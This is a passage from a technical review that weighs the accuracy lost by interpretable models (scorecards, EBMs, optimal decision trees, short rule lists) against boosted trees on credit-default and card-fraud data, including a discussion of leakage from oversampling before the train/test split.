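where α grows as the scorecard's probability gets closer to 50%, so the trees have most influence where the scorecard is least certain. Kanziga and colleagues tested the hybrid on the Taiwan card data and on a household survey from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The survey has no loan outcomes, so the label there is whether a person has a bank account. The "thin-file" group consists of people with little education, no cellphone or no formal job, who would be hard for a lender to score.

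| Test data | Scorecard | XGBoost | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit cards | 0.719 | 0.775 | 0.776 |
| East African survey | 0.854 | 0.873 | 0.869 |
| Thin-file group in the survey | 0.782 | 0.856 | 0.840 |

The hybrid comes within 0.004 of XGBoost on both full datasets. Its lead over the scorecard on the Taiwan data looks inflated, because plain logistic regression without binning scored 0.745 on the same data in TabArena. The thin-file result is too uncertain to show much, since only about 37 of the 1,559 people in that test group had an account.

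It is also doubtful how much of the hybrid is interpretable. Kanziga and colleagues divide the scorecard's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction, and they call a prediction "ML-driven" if the ratio is below 0.7. This includes 65% of the Taiwan cases and 59% of the survey cases, so for most people the hybrid gets its accuracy from the boosted trees. But the ratio is a poor measure because it depends on which outcome is labeled 1, as Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge. If the scorecard gives a 10% risk of default and the trees lower it by 6 points, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.16, or 0.63. If the model predicted repayment instead, the same borrower and correction would give 0.90 / 0.96, or 0.94, which counts as fully interpretable. The choice of label probably explains part of their finding that 68% of people with primary education or less fall in the ML-driven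 region, compared with 36% of those with more schooling. Few people in the first group have accounts, so their predicted probabilities are low, which tends to lower their ratios.

### Number of features

A model with eight inputs is easier to check than one with eighty. Schwartz and colleagues trained XGBoost on 86 columns of Lending Club data, ranked the columns by their average SHAP values, and refitted an EBM and a PLTR model on the highest-ranked ones. Accuracy barely improved beyond about ten columns.

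With all the columns, the EBM had an AUC of 0.674, XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. With the top 20 columns, the EBM scored 0.672 and XGBoost 0.664. Removing three-quarters of the columns lowered the EBM's AUC by only 0.002, and the smaller EBM still scored higher than the full XGBoost model. This is good evidence that most of the columns were unnecessary, but weak evidence that the EBM is better, because Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune XGBoost extensively.

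The reduction from 86 columns to ten removes fewer features than it seems to, because Schwartz and colleagues had turned four categorical features (home ownership, loan purpose, state and length of employment) into a separate yes/no column for each value. The ten remaining columns, one of which is for New York, come from eight original features. The selection also didn't need a black box, because nine of XGBoost's top ten columns are also in the top ten for logistic regression.

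SHAP rankings are less reliable when features are correlated, because SHAP can split importance between two similar features and make both look minor. Schwartz and colleagues therefore dropped the lower-ranked feature of each highly correlated pair outside the top ten and refilled the list to 20. This raised AUC by only 0.002 for XGBoost and 0.0005 for the EBM.

Using too few features lowers accuracy, as the one-feature rule on the FICO data showed. That rule used the external risk estimate, which carries more information than most other single features.

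Some scoring methods limit both the number of features and the size of the weights. RiskSLIM, by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, minimizes log-loss plus a fixed penalty for each feature used. It allows only small whole-number weights, such as −5 to 5, so a loan officer can add up the score by hand. Requiring whole numbers makes the search slow, because the program can't improve a weight by a small amount. FasterRisk, a 2022 successor, first finds good sparse models with fractional weights, then rounds the weights.

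Rounding weights to whole numbers can remove features from the model. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for a recent credit inquiry, 0.4 for a new account and 0.9 for a late payment. Rounding them directly gives 0, 0 and 1, so only the late payment still counts. If the program first multiplies them by 2.5, they become 1, 1 and 2.25, which round to 1, 1 and 2. It then divides the total by 2.5 before converting it to a probability. A borrower with an inquiry and a new account now ties with one who only paid late, though their original totals were 0.8 and 0.9. A few ties like this lower the AUC slightly.

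### Tree size

Programs that build trees from the top down never revisit a split, which can lead to a bad tree. If two features matter only in combination, like the kind of driver and the kind of coupon in the earlier example, no first split reduces the error, so the program has no basis for choosing either feature. An optimal tree program considers whole trees. GOSDT (Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees) minimizes the error rate plus a penalty of λ for each leaf, the same objective as in the earlier argument about label noise. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 borrowers, each leaf adds as much to the objective as 100 misclassified borrowers.

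A full tree with four levels has 15 tests, and with 100 yes/no features there are about 10³⁰ ways to fill them, far too many to try. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes how the search avoids most of this work. For every group of borrowers, the program keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable loss.

1. The upper bound starts at the loss from making the group a single leaf, which is λ plus the group's errors.
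2. The lower bound starts at 2λ, because any split creates at least two leaves. If a single leaf already costs less than that, the leaf is optimal and the program stops working on the group. With λ = 0.01 this settles every group with 100 mistakes or fewer.
3. As the program solves the smaller groups below, the two bounds move toward each other.
4. If the lower bounds for the two sides of one split add up to more than the upper bounds for another split, the first split can't be the best. The program discards it, along with every tree that starts with it.

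For example, if a tree that splits first on the external risk estimate has a loss of 0.31, and no tree that splits first on the number of inquiries can have a loss below 0.32, the program doesn't have to finish searching those trees.

The search is still slow for deep trees or many features. SPLIT, the method of Babbar and colleagues, searches exhaustively through only the first few levels, lets a top-down program finish the branches, and then replaces those branches with optimal ones. They report that this is more than 100 times faster than earlier optimal methods with a negligible loss, because a poor choice near the leaves affects fewer cases than one near the top. "Optimal" also refers only to the yes/no features that the program receives. Their experiments convert numeric features using cut points guessed from an ensemble of trees, so a better tree with other cut points may exist.

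Babbar and colleagues cite studies in which optimal trees were on average one to two percentage points more accurate than top-down trees, and up to ten points on some datasets. But in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found that top-down trees of up to six levels scored slightly higher than GOSDT's on 79 classification datasets from many fields. The top-down trees had many more nodes, and GOSDT took about 100 times as long to train. These findings could both hold if the top-down trees made up for worse splits with extra leaves, in which case the main benefit of optimal search would be a shorter tree.

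The objective is a serious problem when default is rare. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 borrowers default, and that one split separates 1,000 borrowers with 300 defaults from 9,000 borrowers with 200. This split ranks borrowers well, with an AUC of 0.76. But most people in both groups repay, so both leaves predict repayment and the tree makes the same 500 mistakes as a tree with no splits. The optimal tree therefore leaves out the split, which would only add a leaf. A lender can avoid this by counting each missed default as, say, 20 mistakes. The problem doesn't show up in the FICO file because its classes are nearly balanced. Billa and colleagues found that GOSDT's performance was unusually sensitive to class imbalance.

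Accuracy as an objective also explains much of the AUC that small trees lose, even on balanced data. The ties in a small tree's scores cost surprisingly little by themselves. Take a score with an AUC of 0.80, and suppose that the scores of defaulters and of good borrowers follow two normal curves of equal width. Sorting the borrowers into groups by this score, with the best possible cut-offs, gives these AUCs:

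| Number of groups | Highest possible AUC |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.724 |
| 3 | 0.766 |
| 4 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 0.797 |
| no grouping | 0.800 |

Sorting borrowers into ten well-chosen groups lowers AUC by only 0.003, and whole-number scores with ten or more possible totals should lose about as little from ties. The trees on the FICO data lost much more. The one-rule model's AUC of 0.706 was close to the limit for two groups, but the deep optimal tree scored 0.745, below what three well-chosen groups could achieve. Ten groups would have been enough if the tree had assigned borrowers to them well.

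Two things probably prevent that. If the program is scored only on correct yes/no answers, separating a 60% risk from a 90% risk doesn't improve its score, because both count as predicted defaults. A small tree also uses few facts about each borrower. A tree with eight leaves at the same depth applies three yes/no tests to each person, while a scorecard adds up points for all 23 features. More leaves would help with the second problem, but the tree would soon be too large to read.

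Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for classification, counting twice any used for both. They didn't include a black-box baseline. The seven classifiers were logistic regression, the EBM, a GAM built from neural networks, top-down trees, GOSDT, naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent within each class) and k-nearest neighbors. The EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes performed poorly, while the other five overlapped so much that no ranking held across datasets. Dividing the datasets by size, number of features or class balance didn't produce a stable ranking either.

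The overlap is partly due to the measure. Billa and colleagues scored the classifiers mainly by F1, which uses a single cut-off and so doesn't measure how well a model ranks borrowers on the same side of it. They also found no ranking of the classifiers by Brier score, but they did not focus on AUC, on which the deep optimal tree fell behind on the FICO data.

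## Fraud detection

Nearly all the results so far come from loan data. Fraud data differ in ways that change both the accuracy gap and the right way to measure it.

### How fraud differs from credit

Fraud is much rarer than default. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes an XGBoost model that scores about 4.2 million card payments a day at a European retail bank. About 0.08% of them, or some 3,400, are fraudulent.

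Fraudsters also change their behavior to fool the model, so a fair test has to use data from after the training period, as Grover, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *FDB*, Amazon's benchmark of nine fraud and abuse datasets. Cases depend on one another too. One login a day is normal, but a login every minute suggests that somebody has taken over the account. Unlike a borrower's row in the FICO file, which makes sense by itself, a payment's row means little without the payments before it.

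Labels arrive late, often only after a cardholder reads a statement and complains. Suppose a thief uses a card on Monday and Tuesday and the owner reports both payments on Friday. On Tuesday, the card had no known earlier frauds, but a table built the following week would show one for that day's payment. A model trained on that table would look more accurate than it could be in use. Other labels never arrive. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) note in *Turning the Tables* that a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it turned away was a fraudster.

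These conditions give readable rules a practical advantage. *RIFF* (Martins, Bravo and colleagues, 2024) reports that many financial institutions still use rules as their only defense, typically tens to hundreds of them, and that experts adjust the thresholds as new kinds of fraud appear. The paper's main authors work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection.

### Measures for rare frauds

A model can have a nearly perfect AUC even when most of its alerts are false. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. Model A gives its highest scores to 1,000 honest payments and ranks all 100 frauds directly below them. Model B ranks 90 frauds at the top and scatters the other ten at random among the honest payments.

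| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 0% | 90% |
| Precision-recall area | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Model A has the better AUC because it ranks each fraud above 98,900 of the 99,900 honest payments. But a team using it would work through 1,000 false alarms before finding any fraud. If the team flagged the top 1,100 payments, 91% of the alerts would be false.

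Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of frauds a model catches when its cut-off is set to flag a given share of honest payments. A rate of 0.1% means flagging about 100 honest payments here. The measure suits fraud teams, which can review only so many alerts and don't want to block many good customers. Martins and colleagues say the rate usually has to stay under 2%. The system in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) sets its cut-off from a false-alarm budget and recalculates it from recent scores as traffic changes.

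The precision-recall area is the average of the precision at each fraud's position when payments are ranked from riskiest to least risky. Random guessing gives an area roughly equal to the fraud rate, which is 0.001 here, so precision-recall areas from datasets with different fraud rates aren't comparable.

### The European card data

The Université Libre de Bruxelles dataset covers 284,807 card payments made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. Its 30 features are the time, the amount and 28 principal components of the bank's original columns, which remain secret.

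Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026) compared five models on these data in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*. The last two columns of this table convert each model's precision and recall into approximate counts over all 492 frauds.

| Model | AUC | Frauds caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.983 | 375 | 34 |
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 397 | 122 |
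| XGBoost | 0.977 | 404 | 97 |
| Random forest | 0.976 | 374 | 23 |
| Single decision tree | 0.924 | 399 | 172 |

Only the single tree has a clearly worse AUC. The EBM catches fewer frauds than XGBoost but raises about a third as many false alarms, and much of that difference may come from the cut-off used for each model. The comparison favors the EBM because Fazel and colleagues used it to choose the 18 features that every model received.

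Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, quote similar figures from the documentation of InterpretML, the software library that includes the EBM: 0.981 for both the EBM and XGBoost, and 0.979 for logistic regression. Those figures come from the EBM's own developers, but Liyanage and Thayasivam got 0.983 when they ran the EBM themselves. It caught 97 of the 123 frauds in a test set of about 71,000 payments, with 10 false alarms. With so few frauds, the standard error of the recall is nearly four percentage points, so catching four or five more frauds is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

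An earlier table in the paper by Fazel and colleagues gives much lower AUCs, such as 0.773 for one version of logistic regression and 0.877 for the EBM. These values match the formula for a yes/no rule from the FICO section, which averages the shares of frauds and honest payments classified correctly. That version of logistic regression caught 54.5% of frauds and passed nearly 100% of honest payments, for an average of about 77.3%. Treating these values as ordinary AUCs would suggest that the EBM leads logistic regression by 0.10, but its lead in the later comparison is 0.004.

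The EBM's explanations are also hard to interpret on these data. In one of the paper's examples, the component V14 contributes most to the score of a fraudulent transaction, but an analyst can't say what V14 measures.

### The IEEE-CIS data

The gap is much larger on the IEEE-CIS data, which the payments company Vesta supplied for a 2019 competition. The data contain 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and more than 400 columns. Three studies from 2026 compare logistic regression with boosting: *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Han and Wu), *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz), and *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce*.

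| Study | Boosting program | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, boosting | Precision-recall area, logistic regression | Precision-recall area, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Wu | LightGBM | 0.833 | 0.934 | 0.347 | 0.648 |
| Uddin and Aziz | XGBoost | 0.815 | 0.870 | 0.168 | 0.469 |
| *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* | LightGBM | 0.860 | 0.949 | 0.414 | 0.694 |

The AUC gap varies from 0.055 to 0.10, but the gap in precision-recall area is about 0.3 in all three comparisons. In Han and Wu's test set of 118,108 transactions, logistic regression catches about 1,500 of the 4,132 frauds with 2,240 false alarms. LightGBM catches about 2,330 with 1,180 false alarms, which is over 50% more frauds with about half as many false alarms.

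Part of this loss comes from Han and Wu's decision to replace each category with a number, so that one email provider might be 3 and another 17. A boosted tree can separate these codes with a few splits, but logistic regression treats them as amounts, with 17 greater than 3. Logistic regression matched XGBoost on the FICO data after binning, which might also recover some of the loss here.

None of the three studies tested an EBM or a binned scorecard, so the most useful comparison is missing. In TabArena, the EBM closed about 90% of the gap between logistic regression and the best model on large consumer credit tables, and about 60% on the coupon data, where interactions matter more. If it did the same on Han and Wu's data, its AUC would be 0.01 to 0.04 lower than their LightGBM's. That is a guess from other kinds of data, and the loss at the top of the ranking could be larger.

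*Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026), a study of simulated mobile payments, has the same omission. XGBoost's area under the precision-recall curve is 0.566, and logistic regression's is 0.321. The result partly reflects assumptions about how fraudsters behave that were built into the simulation.

### Small rule sets at a fraud-detection company

Feedzai's researchers have tested smaller models than these. Part of their evidence comes from the Bank Account Fraud suite, which Jesus and colleagues released in 2022 and which contains six datasets of a million account applications each. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of the applications are fraudulent, depending on the month. In these cases, fraudsters open an account under a stolen or invented identity and then use up the credit line. A neural network generated the applications after learning to imitate a bank's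 real ones, to which the researchers had added noise to protect the applicants' privacy.

RIFF, the method that Martins and colleagues propose, turns a decision tree into a short list of rules:

1. Fit a small tree and write each leaf as a rule, such as "the account is under two days old and the amount is over $500".
2. On separate data, choose the rule with the highest precision.
3. Remove the cases that this rule covers and choose the most precise rule for the rest.
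4. Stop when the rules together flag 1% of honest cases.

The tests used one dataset from the suite and 3.5 million real transactions that the researchers can't release. Both were out-of-time tests. FIGS is a model that adds up a few small trees. The table gives recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Model | Account applications | Private transactions |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.252 | 0.531 |
| FIGS | 0.210 | 0.394 |
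| Single CART tree | 0.160 | 0.315 |
| Rules from a CART tree | 0.184 | 0.362 |
| Three or four rules from a modified FIGS | 0.155 | 0.382 |
| 13 rules tuned by experts | – | 0.158 |

Three or four rules catch 38% of the frauds in the private data, more than twice as many as the experts' 13 rules, but LightGBM catches 53%. The best small model in each column catches about a sixth fewer account frauds than LightGBM and about a quarter fewer transaction frauds. Small trees lose more on this measure than on accuracy at a mid-range cut-off because only the riskiest 1% or so of cases count, and a small tree may have just one or two leaves there.

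These are a vendor's results for its own method, and outsiders can't check the private half. The researchers fitted the small models on 10% samples of the training data. If LightGBM used all of it, some of its lead comes from having more data. They didn't test an EBM or a logistic regression.

### Oversampling before the split

Many papers report far better results than these on the European card data, often because of one mistake. Since frauds are so rare, researchers commonly add artificial ones so that a model sees more examples. The usual method, SMOTE, takes a fraud xᵢ and one of its nearest neighbors among the other frauds, xₖ, and creates a new case on the line between them:

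x_new = xᵢ + δ(xₖ − xᵢ)

where δ is a random number between 0 and 1. Balancing the European card data this way adds 283,823 artificial frauds, or 577 for every real one.

The test set contains only real payments if the researcher splits the data first and oversamples only the training part. Oversampling before the split makes 99.8% of the frauds in the test set artificial. Each artificial fraud lies between two real ones, and the training set probably contains both, along with hundreds of other points made from the same pair or its neighbors. The test then measures how well the model recognizes near-copies of its training cases.

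Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, reviewed about 20 papers on the European card data and found that many had, or probably had, oversampled before splitting the data. They then made the same mistake deliberately. A network they describe as a single output neuron, which would compute the same formula as logistic regression, reached a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.9%. With 16 hidden neurons, recall rose to 99.9%.

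The balanced test set inflates precision even without the near-copies. A precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.9% on balanced classes imply that the model flags 2.3% of legitimate payments. At the real fraud rate of 0.17%, the same model would have a precision of about 7%, even if its recall stayed the same.

This mistake can also create an accuracy gap. The F1 score of Hayat and Magnier's model rises from 0.958 to 0.996 as they add neurons, because a flexible model can memorize the area around each real fraud and a linear one can't. The complex model would therefore look better at detecting fraud, though it may only be better at recognizing copies of frauds in its training data.

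In *Impact of Sampling Techniques and Data Leakage on XGBoost Performance*, Kabane (2024) compares two XGBoost models. One was trained on data oversampled before the train-test split and reached 99.9% precision and 100% recall. The other was trained on data oversampled after the split and reached 93% and 92.5%. The first model's figures come from another team's paper, so other differences between the models may explain part of the drop. The second model's figures are probably averages over frauds and honest payments. If so, its precision and recall on frauds alone were about 86% and 85%, because any model scores almost 100% on honest payments, and the true drop is about twice as large. The same calculation for a model trained without oversampling gives 93% and 83%, so oversampling with SMOTE caught a few more frauds but also raised more false alarms.

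According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), 36 of 71 papers that propose oversampling methods don't report whether they resampled only the training data. The survey also cites an audit of more than 20 studies of preterm birth, whose near-perfect scores fell sharply once the auditors split the data before oversampling.

Giving each real fraud more weight during training avoids the problem, since it adds no new cases. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) confirmed this on customer-churn data, where the inflation appeared with SMOTE but not with class weights. Artificial frauds can also hurt performance even when researchers keep them out of the test set. Han and Wu trained a neural network to generate frauds from the training data alone, and adding them lowered LightGBM's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.648 to 0.553.

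### Can history features close the gap?

A single row doesn't show how many payments a card made in the past hour, so an analyst has to calculate that count and add it as a feature before either a scorecard or a boosted model can use it. The European bank's system has 87 such features, including the number of payments and total spending over the past hour, day and week, compared with the cardholder's usual behavior. A scorecard could give points to each of these, and an analyst could read them.

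Features based on a user's history can improve fraud detection. In an Amazon benchmark by Grover and colleagues, which used about 150,000 online purchases, four automated tools without such features scored between 0.515 and 0.522 in AUC, barely better than guessing. A version of Amazon Fraud Detector that calculates features from each user's past events scored 0.636. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the gain of more than 0.11 is larger than most of the gaps between models on credit data. The benchmark didn't include an interpretable model with the same features.

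Uddin and Aziz did give logistic regression history features. They built five for each account:

- time since the last transaction
- the amount compared with the average of the past seven days
- transactions in the past 24 hours
- different merchants in the past seven days
- distance from the previous transaction

Logistic regression still had a precision-recall area of only 0.168, compared with 0.469 for XGBoost. One likely reason is that fraud depends on combinations of these features. Six payments in a day may be normal on a card in constant use but alarming on one that has been idle for a month. But a logistic regression without bins or pair terms is the weakest interpretable model to try, and an EBM could represent such combinations.

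Links between accounts may provide further information. Uddin and Aziz also trained a neural network on a graph that connects transactions with the same card account, or with the same address code and product type. Its AUC was 0.925 and its precision-recall area was 0.633, both far higher than their XGBoost's. They say it is unclear whether the links explain the difference. That explanation is doubtful, since Han and Wu's LightGBM scored slightly higher on the same dataset without a graph (0.934 and 0.648).

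Some history features aren't readable themselves. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* feeds LightGBM the coordinates that a neural network assigns to each transaction, along with measures of the shape of the data around it. Even if a team put these numbers into a scorecard and published every point value, an analyst who saw that a payment failed on its third coordinate would have nothing to check. Keeping the whole model readable means giving up whatever accuracy such features add, and none of these studies measures that loss. It can't be measured on the European card data, because nobody outside the bank has the original columns. It can't be measured on the account-fraud suite either, because Jesus and colleagues cut 43 features to 30 before releasing it, partly to keep the more interpretable ones.

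## Lenders' own portfolios, and what a small gap is worth

The public credit tables are small compared with a lender's own files, which may hold millions of loans and several hundred features. On files that large, boosted trees could beat the EBM by more than the few thousandths of AUC seen on public tables. Researchers rarely get access to these files. Those who do usually compare boosting with some form of logistic regression, and the quality of that baseline varies widely.

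### FinRegLab's study of new credit accounts

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) is a study by FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests new data and technology for lending. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One helped fund the study. It covers 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and it combines each person's credit bureau file with their bank account transactions. An account defaulted if, within 12 months, it had a payment at least 90 days late, a write-off, a repossession, a foreclosure or a bankruptcy. The default rate was 2.25%. The researchers fitted their models on 211,237 accounts and tested them on 107,789 others.

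Their baseline was much better than a plain logistic regression. For the models that used credit bureau data, they built five separate regressions, one for each segment of borrowers:

- people with a bankruptcy
- people with other serious trouble in the past 24 months
- people whose serious trouble was older
- people with a clean record and an oldest account of at least five years
- people with a clean record and a shorter history

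In each segment, the researchers used a penalty on the weights to pick out promising features, then dropped the weak ones. They checked the rest by hand and transformed any whose effect was not a straight line. In the technical appendix, Zhao and Cochran explain that they did not bin because grouping values discards detail and their sample was fairly small. That was reasonable with only 4,706 defaulters to fit on across five segments, but it means nobody tested a binned scorecard.

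XGBoost got nearly every available feature and 300 rounds of tuning. These are the AUCs on the held-out accounts:

| Data given to the models | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau data | 0.865 | 0.883 | 0.018 |
| Bureau and bank account data | 0.868 | 0.885 | 0.017 |
| Bank account data only | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.017 |
| A commercial credit score and bank account data | 0.870 | 0.872 | 0.002 |

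The gap nearly disappears in the last row, where a credit score replaces the raw bureau data. Something similar probably happened in the FICO challenge data, where the external risk estimate already summarized much of the credit file. A lender that buys a score and adds a few facts of its own therefore has little to gain from boosting. Boosting helps more when a lender models the raw file, since XGBoost on bureau data alone beat every model built around the score.

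The gap is also wider within groups of similar borrowers than across the whole sample. With bureau data, it is 0.018 overall, but 0.028 among people with recent serious trouble, 0.040 among those with older trouble and 0.023 among those with a clean record. The overall gap is smaller because many of the pairs in the overall AUC match a person from a risky group with one from a safe group, and both models rank most of those pairs correctly. A lender that specializes in people with past delinquencies should expect logistic regression to lose more AUC than the overall 0.018.

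The commercial credit score, used alone, had an AUC of 0.866, which matches the custom-built regressions. Zhao and Cochran note that their test favors models built on the same months of data over a score developed earlier. The match despite this disadvantage suggests that specialists could have built a stronger scorecard for this sample, which would have narrowed the gap.

The regressions with bank account data also used fewer features, typically 10 to 20, while XGBoost could draw on 1,976 from the bank accounts alone. Part of the gap may therefore come from the number of features rather than the form of the model. On the Lending Club data, accuracy barely improved beyond ten columns, but Zhao and Cochran found that removing the weakest features generally made XGBoost worse. This difference is plausible because two years of bank transactions contain many more separate facts than a loan application.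 A person could not realistically interpret an EBM with 1,976 curves.

Zhao and Cochran did not test an EBM, so how far it would fall behind XGBoost on these data is unknown. If it closed 60% to 90% of the gap between the regressions and XGBoost, as it did in TabArena, it would trail XGBoost by 0.002 to 0.007. That is only a rough guess, because these regressions were already better than plain ones and left less easy improvement for an EBM to make.

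### Mortgages, a Spanish bank and Italian companies

*Predictably Unequal?* (2022), a study of US mortgages by Andreas Fuster and co-authors, used far more data. According to slides by co-author Ramadorai (2023), it covered 9.4 million loans made between 2009 and 2013 and defined default as falling at least 90 days behind within three years. The inputs were traditional ones, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The study compared a random forest with several logistic regressions, including a "nonlinear" one that is closer to a scorecard than to plain logistic regression.

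The slides attribute 6% of the AUC gain over the basic logistic regression to adding the borrower's race as a feature, and the other 94% to switching to machine learning. The split was meant to check whether the flexible model gained mainly by inferring race from other features, and it did not. The split is less helpful for measuring how much accuracy interpretable models lose, because the machine-learning part combines gains from curves, which an additive model can also fit, with gains from interactions, which it may miss.

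The benefits were also uneven. According to Zhao and Cochran's summary, the study found that the more accurate models modestly raised acceptance rates for every group. But those models also spread predicted risks more widely, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to end up with a much lower predicted risk. If lenders set interest rates by predicted risk, the differences in rates between groups grow, so a gain in AUC can make money for a lender while some of its customers pay more.

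Better models can't make up for missing information either. Zhao and Cochran also describe work by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, who found that credit scores predict less well for low-income and minority borrowers. Thin and noisy credit files explained up to 70% of this gap, depending on the group. XGBoost improved accuracy only modestly and did not close the gap.

Two central banks have published comparisons on confidential data. *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default* (Alonso and Carbó, Banco de España, 2021) used records from one major Spanish bank. Random forests, XGBoost and other machine-learning models beat ordinary logistic regression and its penalized version, lasso, at both ranking and calibration, although the more complex algorithms did not always predict better. Both baselines are plain linear models.

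Such gains are easy to misread because their size depends on the measure. In a related paper, quoted in Central Banking's *Paper offers method for evaluating machine learning models*, the same two researchers write that advanced models may improve classification by up to 20%. If the measure were AUC, a 20% gain could mean a rise from 0.70 to 0.84. If it were the Gini coefficient, an AUC of 0.70 would equal a Gini of 0.40, and a 20% gain would raise that to 0.48, which is an AUC of 0.74.

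Banca d'Italia's baseline was stronger. The bank assesses the credit of companies whose loans commercial banks pledge as collateral when they borrow from it. In *The Bank of Italy's statistical model for the credit assessment*, Narizzano, Orlandi and Scalia (2024) describe the bank's model, S-ICAS, as a logistic regression with machine-learning components for the variables that are nonlinearly related to default. They kept the regression so that people could interpret the model.

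Columba, Cugliari and Di Virgilio (2026), in *Credit Risk Assessment with Stacked Machine Learning*, found that deep learning still ranked companies better than S-ICAS did, and that ensembles of trees improved on deep learning. This is better evidence that interpretable models lose accuracy than a comparison with plain logistic regression, because S-ICAS can already fit some curves. The result is for companies, however, and the EBM also lost more accuracy on the public Polish bankruptcy data than on the large consumer tables. Columba and colleagues conclude that problems of interpretation rule out fully replacing S-ICAS, and suggest that analysts use post-hoc explanations to see why the two kinds of model disagree about a company.

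### Scorecards built by specialists

FICO has compared boosting with the kind of scorecard it sells, so it has an interest in the result. Gerald Fahner, a senior scientist there, describes the work in a talk for practitioners, *Solving Explainable AI Challenges For The FICO Score*. The FICO score consists of several scorecards. A small decision tree divides the population, for example into people with and without past delinquencies, and each segment has its own scorecard with perhaps 10 or 15 features chosen from about 500.

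Segmentation lets a scorecard capture interactions. If heavy card use is a stronger sign of risk for applicants with a past delinquency, a lender can score them in a separate segment with different points for card use, and each segment's table stays additive. A system with five segments, 15 features per segment and five ranges per feature has 375 point values, but an analyst needs only the 75 for the applicant's segment to explain a decision.

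Fahner says that boosting improved on these scorecards less than some colleagues had hoped. He says it is easy to show a large gain over a very simplistic model, and calls this a "marketing tactic". He gives no AUC, and outsiders can't check the comparison. But his account fits other evidence that the gap shrinks as the baseline gets better at fitting curved relationships.

The larger gain was in labor, since boosting took one week to match or slightly exceed a segmented score that would take many people several months to build. In its own summary of the research, FICO also names efficiency as the main benefit and warns against using unconstrained models in the lending market. An EBM also learns its curves automatically, so a lender can get much of this saving without a black box.

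FICO also tested whether a boosted model gives sensible scores. Fahner's team simulated about ten million US consumers each paying down 90% of their card balances, which should never lower a score. None of them lost points under FICO 9, but 9% did under the boosted model. The drops were very small, but a lender would still struggle to explain to a customer why paying down debt had lowered their score. Monotonicity constraints should remove most such drops, with the small loss in AUC that Koklev measured.

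FICO's solution is to use boosting to design the scorecards:

1. Train a boosted model and record its score for every person in the data.
2. Fit one constrained scorecard that predicts this score, instead of predicting who defaulted.
3. Try many ways of splitting the population in two, with a separate scorecard on each side.
4. Keep the best split if the two scorecards clearly improve on one, and repeat within each side.

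Step 2 helps because the boosted score contains much less noise than the labels. Of 100 people with a true risk of 10%, about ten default, so people with the same risk get different labels. The boosted model gives all of them a score near 10%, so the search for segments is less likely to pick up chance patterns. The lender uses the resulting set of ordinary scorecards directly, so there is no separate explanation that might misrepresent the model.

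In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar conclusion with a hand-built scorecard. They call their work a real-world case study, but they used the public home-equity file from the FICO challenge. They set aside a random quarter of the rows for testing. An algorithm proposed the bins, and an analyst merged any that were too small or broke the required direction of risk. The final scorecard used 16 features.

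The models compared with the scorecard included random forests, XGBoost and two automated systems that ran for up to eight hours. All of them used the data without further preparation, and the complex models beat the scorecard only slightly. The best model on the test data was a logistic regression that fits a smooth curve, called a spline, to each of 13 numeric features. This model is additive, so a person can read it as 13 charts and a few weights.

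Bücker and colleagues attribute the scorecard's good performance to careful preparation and a simple table. They expect machine learning to outperform it as lenders add transaction records and other sources, because preparing hundreds of features by hand becomes too expensive. FinRegLab's result is consistent with that prediction, although it can't separate the effect of better models from that of more features.

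### What 0.01 of AUC is worth

A gap of 0.01 sounds negligible, but its value depends on how many loans a lender makes. Take a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, 5,000 of whom would default, and suppose it approves the safest 80,000. Assume that the scores of good borrowers follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of defaulters follow the same curve shifted up by d. Then

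AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.80 requires d = 1.190, and an AUC of 0.79 requires d = 1.140. The lender approves everyone with a score below a cut-off c, which has to satisfy

95,000 × Φ(c) + 5,000 × Φ(c − d) = 80,000

The first term is the number of good borrowers the lender approves, and the second is the number of defaulters it approves. With an AUC of 0.80, c is 0.921 and the lender approves about 1,970 defaulters. With an AUC of 0.79, c is 0.917 and it approves about 2,060. The better model replaces about 90 defaulters with 90 good borrowers.

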